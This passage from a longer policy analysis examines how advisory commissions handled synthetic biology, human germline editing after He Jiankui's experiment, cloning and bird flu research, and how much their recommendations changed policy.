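A president can start most of the first four kinds of work without new legislation, which makes them attractive to a panel with a deadline. Changing a rule takes legal authority and usually a long procedure. Even the two recommendations in the last row were cautious. The commission wanted risk assessments under existing law, with exceptions, and wanted the government to "consider" mandatory controls only if a security review found serious problems. Officials could follow that second recommendation without adopting any controls.

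Thirteen recommendations gave a federal body a job, but twelve of those jobs went to the Executive Office of the President, which is a collection of White House offices rather than a single office. The commission suggested that the Office of Science and Technology Policy or an existing committee on emerging technologies might do the coordinating. Gutmann also mentioned Holdren, who ran the science office and whom Obama had already named in his letter. The commission could simply have assigned the work to him.

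Recommendation 4 was the most important, because ten others were to be part of the "coordinated approach" it called for. It had no deadline, though six of those ten did. If the White House was slow to decide who would coordinate, all six would start late. In July 2012, a month after the deadline, Medical Xpress' *Synthetic Biology Scorecard finds federal agencies responding to bioethics report* (2012) reported that the government had not fully addressed any of the 18 recommendations.

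### The objection from 58 groups

On the day the report came out, 58 organisations from 22 countries sent Gutmann a letter rejecting its recommendations. The signatories included Friends of the Earth, the Center for Food Safety, Catholic missionary groups and ETC Group (2010), an old critic of the cloning commission. They were probably responding mostly to the November drafts. They made four main complaints:

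- The commission had replaced the precautionary principle, which several treaties recognise, with a concept that had no legal precedent.
- It had paid too little attention to ecological harm.
- It relied on "suicide genes", which make an organism destroy itself, although nobody could guarantee that they would work.
- It trusted scientists to regulate themselves.

The groups wanted a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms until researchers had studied all the environmental and social effects and the public had debated them. They also worried about poorer countries. Companies would need huge amounts of plant material to feed synthetic microbes, and growing it could take land and water from food crops.

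The commission had rejected a halt to "synthetic biology until all risks are identified and mitigated", but the groups proposed a narrower one that would have let laboratory research continue. So the argument that a halt would stop scientists from inventing safeguards hardly applies to their proposal. Gutmann quoted their demand in her 2011 article, but answered only that prudent vigilance lets work on the benefits continue while officials watch for risks.

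The moratorium the groups proposed might never have ended, because nobody can finish studying all the effects of a whole field. Hoffman wanted industry to prove safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" before anyone used the technology outside the laboratory. That requirement would probably have delayed a malaria drug, developed using synthetic biology, that a company was preparing to sell. The commission estimated that malaria killed about a million people a year, most of them young children.

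The treaty argument was also weaker for an American panel than for most others, because the United States has never ratified the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. The groups pointed out that 193 nations had agreed under that convention in October 2010 to apply precaution to synthetic organisms.

Their criticism of suicide genes was stronger. A mutation that disables such a gene helps the microbe survive, so evolution favours the microbes that escape. But the groups were wrong to say that the commission relied only on such methods. It listed them as options, to use only after rigorous testing, and also asked for risk assessments before release. However, the commission did not say how well a safeguard must work, although the 1976 NIH guidelines had set such a standard for weakened bacteria.

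The groups overstated their case on self-regulation, because federal agencies already had binding rules for drugs, chemicals, pesticides and some crops. But the NIH laboratory guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, and private companies followed them by choice. The groups also noticed that no recommendation gave laboratory workers a right to know which organisms they had been exposed to, although the Cambridge review board of 1976 had included protections for workers.

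By March 2012 the coalition had grown to 111 groups and was asking for mandatory rules specific to synthetic biology, according to Common Dreams (2012).

### The commission's case

The commission first argued that the Venter team had made a technical advance but had not created life, because it had started from a natural genome and a living cell. The genome the team copied had about a million chemical letters, compared with more than three billion in the human genome. The commission also heard little religious opposition. A Catholic Church official had praised the work as a sign of human intelligence, and secular critics used the phrase "playing God" more often than religious groups did.

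This was a good answer to the headlines of May 2010, but it did not address safety. A slightly altered natural bacterium could harm an ecosystem whether or not anyone had created life. The commission also expected the true creation of life to remain remote for the foreseeable future. In July 2026 Matthew Herper reported in *Stat* that researchers had made what they say may count as the first synthetic cell. If they are right, the moral objections should be revisited under Recommendation 10, but the commission never said who should do it.

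Second, the commission argued that the government could adapt existing oversight. Agencies usually judged a new organism by comparing it with its known relatives, and the commission thought this had worked well. NIH was already revising its guidelines, and in October 2010 the government had advised companies that sell DNA on how to screen orders. Synthetic biologists similarly argued in *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* that they used the same methods as genetic engineers and so posed no unique safety threat.

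But the risk depends on the organism, and comparing it with known organisms works only if it has a close relative. *Regulation of Synthetic Biology* cites a 2017 National Academies forecast that biotechnology products would become more numerous and complex within five to ten years. Mirror bacteria are the extreme case, since nothing like them exists. *Human-capital architecture for biosafety and responsible synthetic biology*, a 2026 paper, suggests that research on mirror life may be uncertain enough to justify strong precaution. Prudent vigilance seems right for a near copy of a familiar microbe, but the 58 groups had the better rule for an organism that has no relatives and that nobody could recall after release.

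The commission also declared that no new regulation was needed before asking officials to find out whether anyone could legally release a synthetic organism without a risk assessment. Gutmann admitted in Wadman's *US report sets ground rules for artificial life* that the agencies could not assure the commission that they were coordinating their oversight. The commission should have said that it could not yet tell whether new rules were needed, and that it would decide once it had the answer. A sunset clause would at least have forced a review by a set date.

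Richard Ebright, who later criticised the bird flu experiments, called the report "very thin gruel". He wanted institutional review of all synthetic biology work and national review of the most dangerous experiments. Greg Kaebnick of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, liked the call for continuing review but thought the applications were much closer than the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues implied. The commission seems to have treated benefits and risks differently. Its slides for Obama's science advisers listed three "near term benefits" and described the major risks as "still far off". This is partly reasonable, because a company can make a drug in a closed tank without releasing anything outdoors. But the groups doubted that tanks would always stay closed, and the commission had no evidence that they would.

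### Recommendation 7, rewritten

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, complained in *President's Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues* (2011) that the report had little about accountability. David Rejeski, who ran the center's synthetic biology project, wanted someone to measure progress, publish the data and keep up the pressure.

Government auditors have a lot of experience writing recommendations that can be acted on. In *How to Get Action on Audit Recommendations* (1991), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, told its staff to write recommendations that call for action and to follow them up aggressively. It added that the benefit comes from the action, not the recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* includes a good example, a recommendation that the heads of the Food and Drug Administration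 and NIH update a written agreement, with a list of what the new version should contain. *How to Close IG, GAO or ITA Recommendations*, a US Commerce Department checklist, has staff ask why they should act, what they will do, who will do it, how, and when they will start and finish.

A commission usually knows too little about an agency to specify how the agency should carry out a recommendation. But it can give each recommendation an owner, an action, a deadline and a measure of completion that an outsider could check.

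Recommendation 7 is a good one to test, because it was close to what the critics wanted and had neither an owner nor a date. The commission wrote that "reasonable risk assessment should be carried out" before anyone released a synthetic organism outdoors. The assessment should include plans for a staged release "as appropriate", and officials could consider exceptions in emergencies or for products much like approved ones. A clearer version might read:

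> By 16 June 2012, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy should publish a list of the kinds of synthetic organism that someone might release outdoors, such as microbes, algae, plants and animals. For each kind, the list should name the agency that must approve a written risk assessment before a release, and the law that allows the agency to refuse. Until the list is published, no federal agency should fund or approve a release without publishing such an assessment, including a plan for releasing the organism in stages. An agency may make an exception only in a declared emergency, or for an organism that it finds equivalent to an approved product, and should publish its reasons within 30 days. The work is complete when the list names an agency and a law for every kind of organism, or when the director has asked Congress for the missing powers.

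The White House science office is responsible because the regulators cannot give one another orders. The deadline is 18 months, the time the commission allowed for finding gaps in risk assessment, because the list depends on that work. Anyone could check whether the list is complete by looking for blank spaces.

Prudent vigilance also did not specify what happens without an assessment. Under the rewrite, the release does not go ahead, at least where a federal agency has a say. A private company whose organism fell outside every agency's powers could still release it, but the list would show that gap. The 58 groups would still have objected, because commercial use in closed tanks would continue. Some commission members might have objected too, ending the panel's unanimity, because it is easier to agree on the word "reasonable" than on exactly what should stop.

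A precise recommendation can still be wrong, for example if it gives an office a job it has no staff to do. The commission could have sent Holdren a draft like this in the four weeks after the Atlanta meeting and asked whether his office could finish the list by June 2012.

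## Working across borders: human germline editing after 2018

Unlike President Obama's commission, which made its 18 recommendations to one government, the experts who responded to He Jiankui's gene-edited twins in November 2018 had to advise every country. No country was obliged to follow their advice. They gave their first judgement within days, but their last report came out more than two and a half years later.

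### The warnings before the twins

He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool developed from a bacterial defense against viruses. It changes DNA at a chosen place much more accurately than earlier methods. By early 2015, researchers in China had tried it on human embryos that could not have survived. The Hastings Center recounts that two groups of scientists published warnings that March. "Don't Edit the Human Germline" appeared in *Nature*, and the other article, in *Science*, came from a group convened by CRISPR's co-inventor Jennifer Doudna.

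In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a three-day summit in Washington. The organisers concluded, in *On Human Gene Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology), that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular use. Research on embryos could continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. Somatic editing, which changes cells that patients do not pass on to their children, could also continue because regulators already had ways to assess such treatments. The organisers also asked the academies to create a permanent forum, since each country makes its own rules but "the human genome is shared among all nations".

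The US academies published a longer report in 2017, and Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics followed in 2018. Neither proposed a ban, and both warned against using germline editing to enhance people, according to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019).

By late 2018, scientists broadly agreed in writing about what they should not yet do, but they had no international body to tell if somebody did it anyway. Cohen reports that at least half a dozen scientists knew that He Jiankui had implanted edited embryos or planned to, and kept quiet at his request. Greely (2019) explains why they might have hesitated. Scientists depend on confidentiality when they review one another's papers and grant applications, and reporting a colleague will almost certainly ruin the relationship. Paediatricians who report suspected child abuse also often lose the family as patients,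 even though strong state laws back them.

### Within days in Hong Kong

The news broke just before the second international summit, in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui described his work. The organising committee, with 14 members from eight countries, was already meeting. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the committee called the claim "deeply disturbing" and criticised the experiment for its inadequate medical reason, poor design, failure to protect participants properly and lack of transparency. The fathers had HIV, and WHO's committee later noted that sperm washing, an established way to avoid passing on the virus, would have been a reasonable alternative.

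The organisers did not yet know whether the twins' DNA had changed, but they said the procedure was irresponsible even if the claim proved true. Harold Shapiro, in his letter about the cow-human cells, had also made a judgement that did not depend on facts that were still unknown.

The rest of the statement was less well timed. The committee said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" from laboratory research to clinical trials, because the science had progressed. Its criteria for future trials included "attention to societal effects", where the 2015 summit had required broad societal consensus, and it expected public acceptance to vary between countries. The organisers may already have planned to say this when the news broke, but it gave critics a reason to think that scientists wanted to go ahead with a more careful version of what they had just condemned.

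### A five-year halt or strict regulation

On 13 March 2019, five days before WHO's committee first met, *Nature* published a call for a moratorium by 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries. They included Eric Lander, president of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts, and Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause in 1974. Francis Collins, the NIH director, endorsed it. Cohen and the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* describe the terms:

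- Governments would voluntarily promise not to allow any clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years.
- After that, a country that wanted to permit a particular use would give public notice and allow about two years for debate. It would also have to justify the use in international consultations and establish broad support at home.
- Somatic editing would continue.

The signers did not want a treaty ban, which they considered too rigid and too difficult to negotiate.

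Scientists who opposed a moratorium agreed that nobody should use germline editing yet. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974 and chaired the Hong Kong committee, saw no need for a moratorium and said its supporters were turning the issue into "one of semantics". Doudna had supported a moratorium in 2015, but told Scientific American that the time for one had passed. She wanted international requirements with consequences for anyone who broke them. If scientists ever went ahead, she wanted standards for accurate edits, informed parents and monitoring of the children. According to BioEdge, she objected that a moratorium would be "of indefinite length" and offer no route to responsible use. Advisory Board (2019) reports that she also feared it would drive scientists underground.

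The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* pointed out that the complaint about length does not fit a proposed five-year moratorium. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes other critics, who thought a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui because he worked in secret and ignored a clear consensus. They were probably right, but published standards would not have deterred him either. Lander admitted that nobody could legally force a country to comply, and said the signers were relying on "international opprobrium".

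Helen O'Neill of University College London thought the call was unnecessary because so many countries already had laws against germline editing. A 2020 survey cited by WHO's committee supports her. Of 96 countries with relevant policies, 70 prohibited germline editing for reproduction, five prohibited it with exceptions, and none permitted it. The other 21 had unclear policies or none that addressed it. No US law forbade it, but Congress used a budget clause, which it has to renew every year, to stop the drug regulator from reviewing applications for trials. A shared pledge would therefore have mattered most in the 21 countries without a clear rule, and in any country considering relaxing its rules.

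Some people wanted much more. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, called for a legally binding international prohibition. Benjamin Hurlbut, who had criticised Asilomar for its narrow agenda, supported a moratorium but thought it would be worthless unless countries used the time for serious public debate.

In March, WHO's committee said that clinical use would be irresponsible "at this time" but did not call for a moratorium, according to the journalist William New (2019) in *WHO Human Gene Editing Expert Group*. In July the Director-General said that regulators in all countries should not allow any more work in this area "until its implications have been properly considered". He set no date and did not say who would decide when that condition was met. He was in effect asking for an open-ended moratorium, though WHO had avoided the word.

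The committee later recognised the problem, recommending in WHO's 2021 framework that a moratorium have specific milestones or an expiry date. By that test, the proposal in *Nature* was the better interim measure.

It is hard to tell whether the Director-General's July statement changed anything. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to edit embryos for couples in which the woman had HIV. When he couldn't find volunteers, he suggested editing for dwarfism, deafness or blindness instead. That October the Russian health ministry called such work premature and said it would not approve it. WHO's committee took this as proof that countries had heeded the statement. The committee may be partly right, since a ministry official had observed its August meeting. But the ministry relied on its own 2012 decree and might have refused Rebrikov anyway.

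### Two bodies and one subject

The academies announced their own commission on 22 May 2019, almost six months after the news. Victor Dzau and John Skehel, who chaired the commission's oversight board, welcomed WHO's committee, which would work in parallel, according to the Royal Society's *New international commission launched on clinical use of heritable human genome editing* (2019).

| | WHO committee | International Commission |
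|---|---|---|
| Charge | How institutions, countries and the world should govern all human genome editing | What science, medicine and ethics would require of any clinical germline editing, if society accepted it |
| Members | 18, from 15 countries | 18, from 10 countries |
| Method | Six meetings, two online consultations, 17 meetings on particular topics | Three meetings, one with a workshop, four webinars, a call for evidence |
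| Report expected | Between September 2020 and March 2021 | Spring 2020 |
| Report published | 12 July 2021 | 3 September 2020 |

The International Commission had the more manageable question, though the Royal Society's *Statement of Task* still covered everything from correcting severe inherited diseases to enhancement. The members decided that they could describe a responsible path for only one kind of use, preventing serious diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Even that path was limited to parents who had no other option, or only extremely poor ones, for having a genetically related child without the disease. He Jiankui's experiment would not have qualified because it aimed at resistance to an infection.

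The Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020) sets out the stages:

1. Researchers show in the laboratory that they can make the intended change reliably without causing others, and that edited embryos develop as well as ordinary ones from in vitro fertilisation.
2. The country decides whether to permit the use, after a broad discussion of the social and ethical issues.
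3. Doctors test a few cells from each embryo. Every cell must have the intended change, and none may show an unintended one.
4. If a regulator approves a pregnancy, doctors monitor it closely and follow the children into adulthood.

Before anyone began clinical use, an international scientific panel would check whether the evidence was good enough. A separate international body would have to consider any new category of use. This gives scientists a clear test, but it leaves each country to decide the hardest question, whether society should accept germline editing at all.

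WHO's committee made recommendations in nine areas. The most practical of them dealt with finding out what scientists were doing:

- **Registry:** WHO should keep a public list of clinical trials that use human genome editing, and help scientists to build another for laboratory research on embryos and germline cells.
- **Reporting:** WHO should lead the creation of a confidential way to report illegal, unethical or unsafe work, with a clear investigation process and protection for those who speak up.
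- **Location:** the Director-General should declare that research on somatic or germline editing belongs only in countries with their own rules and oversight.
- **Review:** WHO should start reviewing progress within three years.

A registry depends on scientists being honest about their work. The committee knew that clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments had listed the treatments in trial registries to make them look legitimate, so it wanted ethics approval before registration and a small expert group to watch the entries. Those checks would help against misleading entries, but a scientist could still hide an experiment by not registering it. Funders and journals can put some pressure on scientists by requiring registration, but only on those who need their money or want to publish with them. The reporting route would have been more useful than a registry in 2018, when several people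 already knew about He Jiankui's experiment. WHO planned to receive reports itself, at least at first, and pass them to whichever regulator, ministry, academy, journal or funder could act.

The committee's other main product was a governance framework for officials in any country. It lists values, 12 kinds of policy tool, and questions to ask, and it works through seven scenarios, including one about a clinic that offers germline editing abroad.

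### Why the WHO report took 31 months

Most of the 31 months was planned. WHO needed three months to appoint the members and bring them together. At the end of the first meeting, officials told reporters that the work would take 18 months, while WHO announced two years in its press release. The report therefore came between four and ten months late, and the committee said the pandemic had caused "unavoidable delays".

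One reason was the committee's broad charge. People regularly asked why it was studying somatic editing, which some countries already regulated. The committee replied that the Director-General's charge explicitly included somatic editing, and that clinics were offering unproven treatments in places with weak oversight. Both points are fair, but the surprise of 2018 concerned embryos, and countries were waiting for advice about those.

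Consultation also took time. The committee heard from 71 groups in its meetings on particular topics, besides those at its main meetings. In Cape Town in February 2020 it met patients' representatives, disability experts, and the San Council of South Africa, whose community has written its own code for visiting researchers. These meetings informed its advice on "ethics dumping", in which researchers move work that their own country would forbid to a country with fewer rules. A panel of geneticists in Washington might well have missed this problem. The committee admitted that it had not solved the language problem, since most of the debate and related material is online and in only a few languages.

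The committee also had no power to bind states. It wrote that it "encourages but cannot mandate" a coordinated global approach. When Clinton's cloning commission reported, the president could send Congress a bill the same day. WHO's committee had to write something that nearly 200 governments, with different laws and religions, might choose to use, so its framework consists largely of questions and options. The members considered a permanent international body, with the UN's climate science panel as one model, but found that every version would cost considerably more than the world was spending on the subject, so they settled for an ongoing process run by WHO and its partners.

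This conflicted with the International Commission's proposal ten months earlier to create two new international bodies. Governments asking whether the world needed a permanent panel could find support for either answer.

Margaret Hamburg, co-chair of WHO's committee, had warned the commission about this in August 2019, saying that failing to cooperate could produce contradictory messages, competition for scarce money and gaps that irresponsible scientists could use. The two groups did cooperate. The commission planned a session on governance with two members of WHO's committee, and Lowry says that the commission's report informed WHO's. The basic division of work also held, with the commission covering safety and efficacy and WHO's committee covering governance, except on questions that belonged to both, such as permanent bodies and how to report misconduct.

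### What to say early and what to leave for later

People who have already agreed on the rules are best placed to make an early statement. In Hong Kong, they happened to be in the same building. A convener can't count on that, but can keep a list of the organisers of the last relevant summit and ask them for a one-page statement within a week. This need not create a rival to a later formal committee, since four members of the Hong Kong committee went on to join WHO's.

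The page should say which existing rule the work seems to break, what regulators should refuse for now, and where people who know more can report it. The refusal, like any pause, needs an expiry date, perhaps a year away. Ideas about how the technology might one day proceed belong in the later report.

The convener should then adopt the statement faster than WHO's Director-General did. An organisation that needs its members' political support may find such a cautious delay hard to avoid, but his committee's judgement was little more controversial than what the academies had said in 2015.

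A commission can deliver its work in stages. WHO's committee asked for a registry in March 2019, and WHO launched a pilot version that August, almost two years before the framework. The committee could have dealt with the reporting route early too, because the need for one was obvious from the first week. Somatic editing could have waited for a second volume.

Two bodies working on the same subject should exchange draft charges before either starts, and their chairs should agree on which body will answer any question that falls to both. If they can't agree, the bodies should publish one joint answer or explain in both reports why they disagree.

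Neither body was asked to investigate the twins' case, although the Hong Kong organisers wanted the claim verified. WHO officials said in March 2019 that their committee was not there to investigate cases, and the academies asked theirs only about future uses. That left the Chinese authorities. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence, because China had no specific offence of editing embryos for reproduction, although it had created one by the time WHO reported. A criminal court can decide whether the accused broke the law without telling other doctors what happened to the children's DNA or what care they may need. A convener should ask for a separate inquiry into those questions, by geneticists and doctors who can examine the evidence in confidence, at the same time as it asks for advice on policy.

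## What became of the recommendations

WHO's genome editing committee, the last of these panels to finish, reported in July 2021, so governments have had more than five years to act on all the advice. They turned some of it into rules within weeks and put no official in charge of other parts. The panels' influence is harder to judge, because officials sometimes adopt recommendations they would have carried out anyway.

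### Ways to measure influence

A report can lead to a law, a change in an agency's rules or a new body. It can also change what scientists do even if no official acts, or supply terms that people use in later arguments. A report often succeeds by one of these measures and fails by another.

Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, compared the reports of two earlier American panels. The National Commission worked on research ethics from 1974 to 1978, and the President's Commission covered medicine more broadly from 1980 to 1983. Gray searched databases for citations and sent questionnaires to former members and staff. Fourteen people from the President's Commission replied. The table shows four of that commission's reports. The Federal Register is where US agencies publish their rules.

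| Report | Court cases citing it | Federal Register citations | Law review citations | Respondents who saw a critical effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* | 36 | 5 | 71 | 12 |
| *Defining Death* | 7 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| *Protecting Human Subjects* | 0 | 37 | 0 | 2 |
| *Splicing Life*, on genetic engineering | 0 | 11 | 15 | 3 |

All 37 Federal Register citations of *Protecting Human Subjects* came from a single recommendation, that federal agencies should share one set of rules for research on people. Law reviews ignored the report, and five respondents thought it was going unused. *Defining Death* looks minor in the citation counts, but most states adopted its definition in their laws, which Gray's databases did not cover. Gray had worked for both panels. Only five of the 18 former President's Commission members he asked returned the questionnaire,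 so the last column mostly reflects staff views.

In *A Broader Bioethics*, Schwartz finds only two American bioethics reports that indisputably transformed policy: *Defining Death* and the National Commission's Belmont Report on the principles of research ethics. Neither responded to a sudden scientific announcement.

Dyck Brian and Cook-Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, argue that commissions have legitimate uses besides changing policy. In 1994, an NIH panel recommended allowing scientists to create embryos for research. Within hours, President Clinton rejected that proposal while adopting many of the panel's others. The panel may have felt undermined, but its report let him take a middle position. Such a report does fairly well if judged by how many of its recommendations were adopted, but badly if judged by its effect on the most disputed question.

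None of these measures shows what would have happened without the report. The order of events and what officials and scientists were already doing both help in judging its influence. A report cannot have caused a law that came before it, for example.

### Recombinant DNA: a committee that lasted 44 years

NIH's guidelines of June 1976 are the clearest success. NIH paid for most of the research, its director could issue the rules without Congress, and most scientists preferred clear rules to uncertainty. NIH began loosening the guidelines with the revision at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. The Asilomar organisers had expected this when they called their containment levels interim.

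Congress debated laws on recombinant DNA for several years but passed none. Without the guidelines, Congress or more cities would probably have written their own rules, as Cambridge did, and laws are harder to relax than guidelines. The committee's largest effect may have been to make a federal law seem unnecessary.

The committee lasted because it took on new work. After *Splicing Life* appeared in 1982, NIH gave the committee a subcommittee on human gene therapy, and Gray's respondents thought the report had helped bring this about. Dyck Brian and Cook-Deegan call the report the basis for the whole committee. That must be a mistake, since NIH had created the committee eight years before the report came out, but it shows how easily people can credit a well-known report with decisions made by others.

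The committee went on to review gene therapy proposals in public. In 1999 a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee then received stronger oversight powers, according to the trade journalist Melinda Young. Twenty years later NIH decided that the committee's reviews duplicated those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and of local committees. NIH (2019) explained that only about 20 per cent of gene therapy proposals had gone through the committee's public review. After NIH narrowed the criteria for review in 2016, only 1 per cent qualified.

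James Wilson, who edited a gene therapy journal, agreed in an editorial reported by Medical Xpress (2018) that it was time to end the reviews and said the committee had done its job well. Wilson had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, so he was not a neutral judge of the oversight that followed. Young points out that NIH also closed its national database of gene transfer studies. In April 2019 NIH renamed the committee and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies. Local biosafety committees still check the laboratory work.

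The word "Asilomar" has also lasted as a name for scientists meeting to restrain themselves. In February 2025 a fiftieth anniversary conference at the same centre took up artificial intelligence, organisms that ordinary containment might not hold, and biological weapons, which the organisers had left off the agenda in 1975. Admirers and critics of the first meeting may both be right about its influence. Admirers point to the safety record since, while critics such as Benjamin Hurlbut think it taught scientists to expect to write their own rules.

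### Cloning: agreement on the ban, but no law

Congress did not pass the bill that Clinton had sent it on the day the cloning commission reported. In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced that he intended to clone a person, and members of Congress responded with bills for a permanent ban or a moratorium. Medical organisations, the biotechnology industry and many scientists opposed these bills, and none became law, according to *Human Cloning*, a report for Congress (Johnson and Williams, 2006).

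Almost everyone in Congress wanted to stop the birth of a cloned child, but later attempts at a ban failed because members disagreed about cloning embryos for research, a question the commission had set aside. The House passed a bill against both, but it stalled in the Senate. Senator Orrin Hatch repeatedly proposed banning only the birth of cloned children, without success, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The journal, which favours a complete ban, also describes a 2001 bill for a ten-year ban that never came to a vote.

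The FDA and some states filled part of the gap. The FDA treats any attempt to clone a person in the United States as illegal without its approval. In April 2001 it investigated a West Virginia laboratory belonging to Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, and the laboratory closed soon afterwards. Eiseman reported in 1999 that five states had prohibited human cloning. Several states now allow scientists to create cloned embryos but forbid anyone to place them in a womb. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015) objects that such laws in effect require people to destroy the embryos or keep them frozen for ever.

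Nobody has proved the birth of a cloned child, but the commission does not deserve the credit for that. Clonaid claimed 13 such babies but produced no evidence. The Scottish team had fused 277 eggs with adult cells to get one lamb, and cloning remained inefficient in other animals. Germany, Britain and several other countries had banned human cloning before the commission reported. Clinton had also decided on the American ban on federal funding himself, three months before the report.

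The commission's idea of a ban with a review date had more success than its bill. In 2002 the National Academies recommended a legal ban on cloning to produce children and said the government should reconsider it within five years. The same year President George W. Bush's bioethics council unanimously supported a ban on cloning to produce children and voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. It is hard to tell whether either body took the idea from the 1997 report.

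RAND's *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003), by Elisa Eiseman, traced the responses to all 120 recommendations that the cloning commission made in its five years. The recommendations appeared in six reports, on subjects that included stem cells and clinical trials in poorer countries. Eiseman looked at responses from the president, Congress, federal agencies, scientific societies, foundations, other countries and international organisations. Congress had passed no law based on any of the recommendations, but the agencies responsible for much of the federal research on people, NIH above all, had adopted several and written guidelines based on them.

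The study is good evidence about which kind of official acts on bioethics advice, but weaker evidence that the commission caused the changes, because an agency may adopt advice that matches its own plans. Eiseman also seems to have prepared the study for the commission, and had written a background paper for the cloning report, which could have biased the study in the commission's favor. Such a bias would not explain the main finding, that no law followed.

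*Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, was harsher. It questioned the value of Clinton's commission and Bush's council when so many issues remained unresolved. Resolving those issues is a high standard, since neither body had the power to do so.

### Bird flu: four policies in 13 years

The board's advice on the two bird flu papers became moot once both were published. The lasting change was in how officials review experiments before they start. In a policy issued during the board's March 2012 meeting, the US government told agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy took the term "dual use research of concern", and most of its definition, from a framework the board had written in 2007, which officials adopted only after the bird flu crisis made them want it.

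Several more changes followed:

- **October 2014:** after accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.
- **December 2017:** the health department ended the pause and began reviewing such projects before it funded them.
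- **May 2024:** after the COVID-19 pandemic and another review by the board, the White House science office published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.
- **5 May 2025:** the day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and told the science office to replace the new policy within 120 days. That deadline passed in September without a replacement.

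Each change followed a new alarm or a change of government, so officials might have made most of them without the 2012 review. The board still had some effect, because the government could ask it in 2016 and 2023 how to oversee this research, long after an ad hoc panel on the bird flu papers would have dissolved. But a standing board did not produce stable rules. A scientist who began a five-year flu project in 2012 would have seen the funding rules change partway through.

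### The synthetic genome's scorecard

The Wilson Center, which had complained that the synthetic genome report lacked accountability, began tracking progress itself. In February 2012, 14 months after the report, it launched a public web scorecard covering 17 of the 18 recommendations and invited people to submit examples of work that met them.

By July 2012, according to the centre's release on Medical Xpress, there had been some federal activity on 13 of the 17 recommendations, but the government had fully addressed none. The centre counted six that were due by mid-June and found some activity on five of them. The four recommendations with no activity included risk assessments before release (Recommendation 7) and the search for reliable ways to contain synthetic organisms, the two subjects on which the 58 protesting groups had been most insistent.

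Thirteen out of 17 overstates the progress, because a recommendation needed only "some activity" to count. The centre's recent examples were a White House working group, the last of three meetings between American, British and Chinese participants, and a national plan for the biotechnology economy. The government might well have produced the economic plan without any advice on ethics.

The government took these steps in the four months or so after the scorecard appeared, so the scorecard may have influenced them. But the commission's 18-month deadline fell in the same period, and the two effects are impossible to separate. The commission, which knew the recommendations well, lasted for six years after making them, until January 2017, and wrote ten reports.

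### Germline editing: new laws and new companies

In December 2020, before any panel had reported on governance, China's legislature made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. WHO's final report came out seven months later, so it cannot have been the cause. He Jiankui's trial, which had shown that China lacked such an offence, is the more likely cause. The international condemnation of 2018 and 2019 must have added pressure, although it did not come only from WHO. In 2024 China's science ministry published ethical guidelines that ruled out clinical germline editing.

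The position in South Africa is less clear. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for research on heritable editing. Some scholars read these as permission, but others thought the country's health law still forbade such research. By 2025 governments had created neither of the two permanent international bodies that the academies' commission proposed.

In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, tested the consensus by announcing that they would work on editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive also announced almost $30 million in funding. The companies' founders say they will begin with research and go further only if the editing is safe. In May 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on clinical use of such editing, twice as long as the one proposed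 in *Nature* in 2019, which several leading researchers had opposed. Companies that treat patients with somatic editing have good reason to fear another scandal.

The academies' technical standard is still useful here, because anyone can ask a company whether it can test every embryo as the commission described. WHO's registry and reporting route are less useful when a company announces its plans, but they would matter if a company moved its work to a country with weak rules, one of the dangers the committee described.

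### What larger samples show

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, ran statistical tests on all 51 US commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006 (*The Impact of National Security Commissions*, 2011). Tama expected commissions to have more effect if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch created them rather than Congress, and if they had a narrow task.

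*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with Tama's reply, describes the two measures Tama used. The first was whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. The second came from 209 interviews, in which participants and officials rated a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

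The results supported all three expectations. The effect of a crisis is the most surprising, because politicians often appoint crisis commissions to relieve pressure on themselves. Tama argues that a disaster or scandal makes the existing policy unpopular, and that a unanimous report from respected members of both parties then gives everyone something specific to support. He thinks political credibility usually matters more than technical expertise. Tama reports in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011) that more than two-thirds of the commissions were unanimous.

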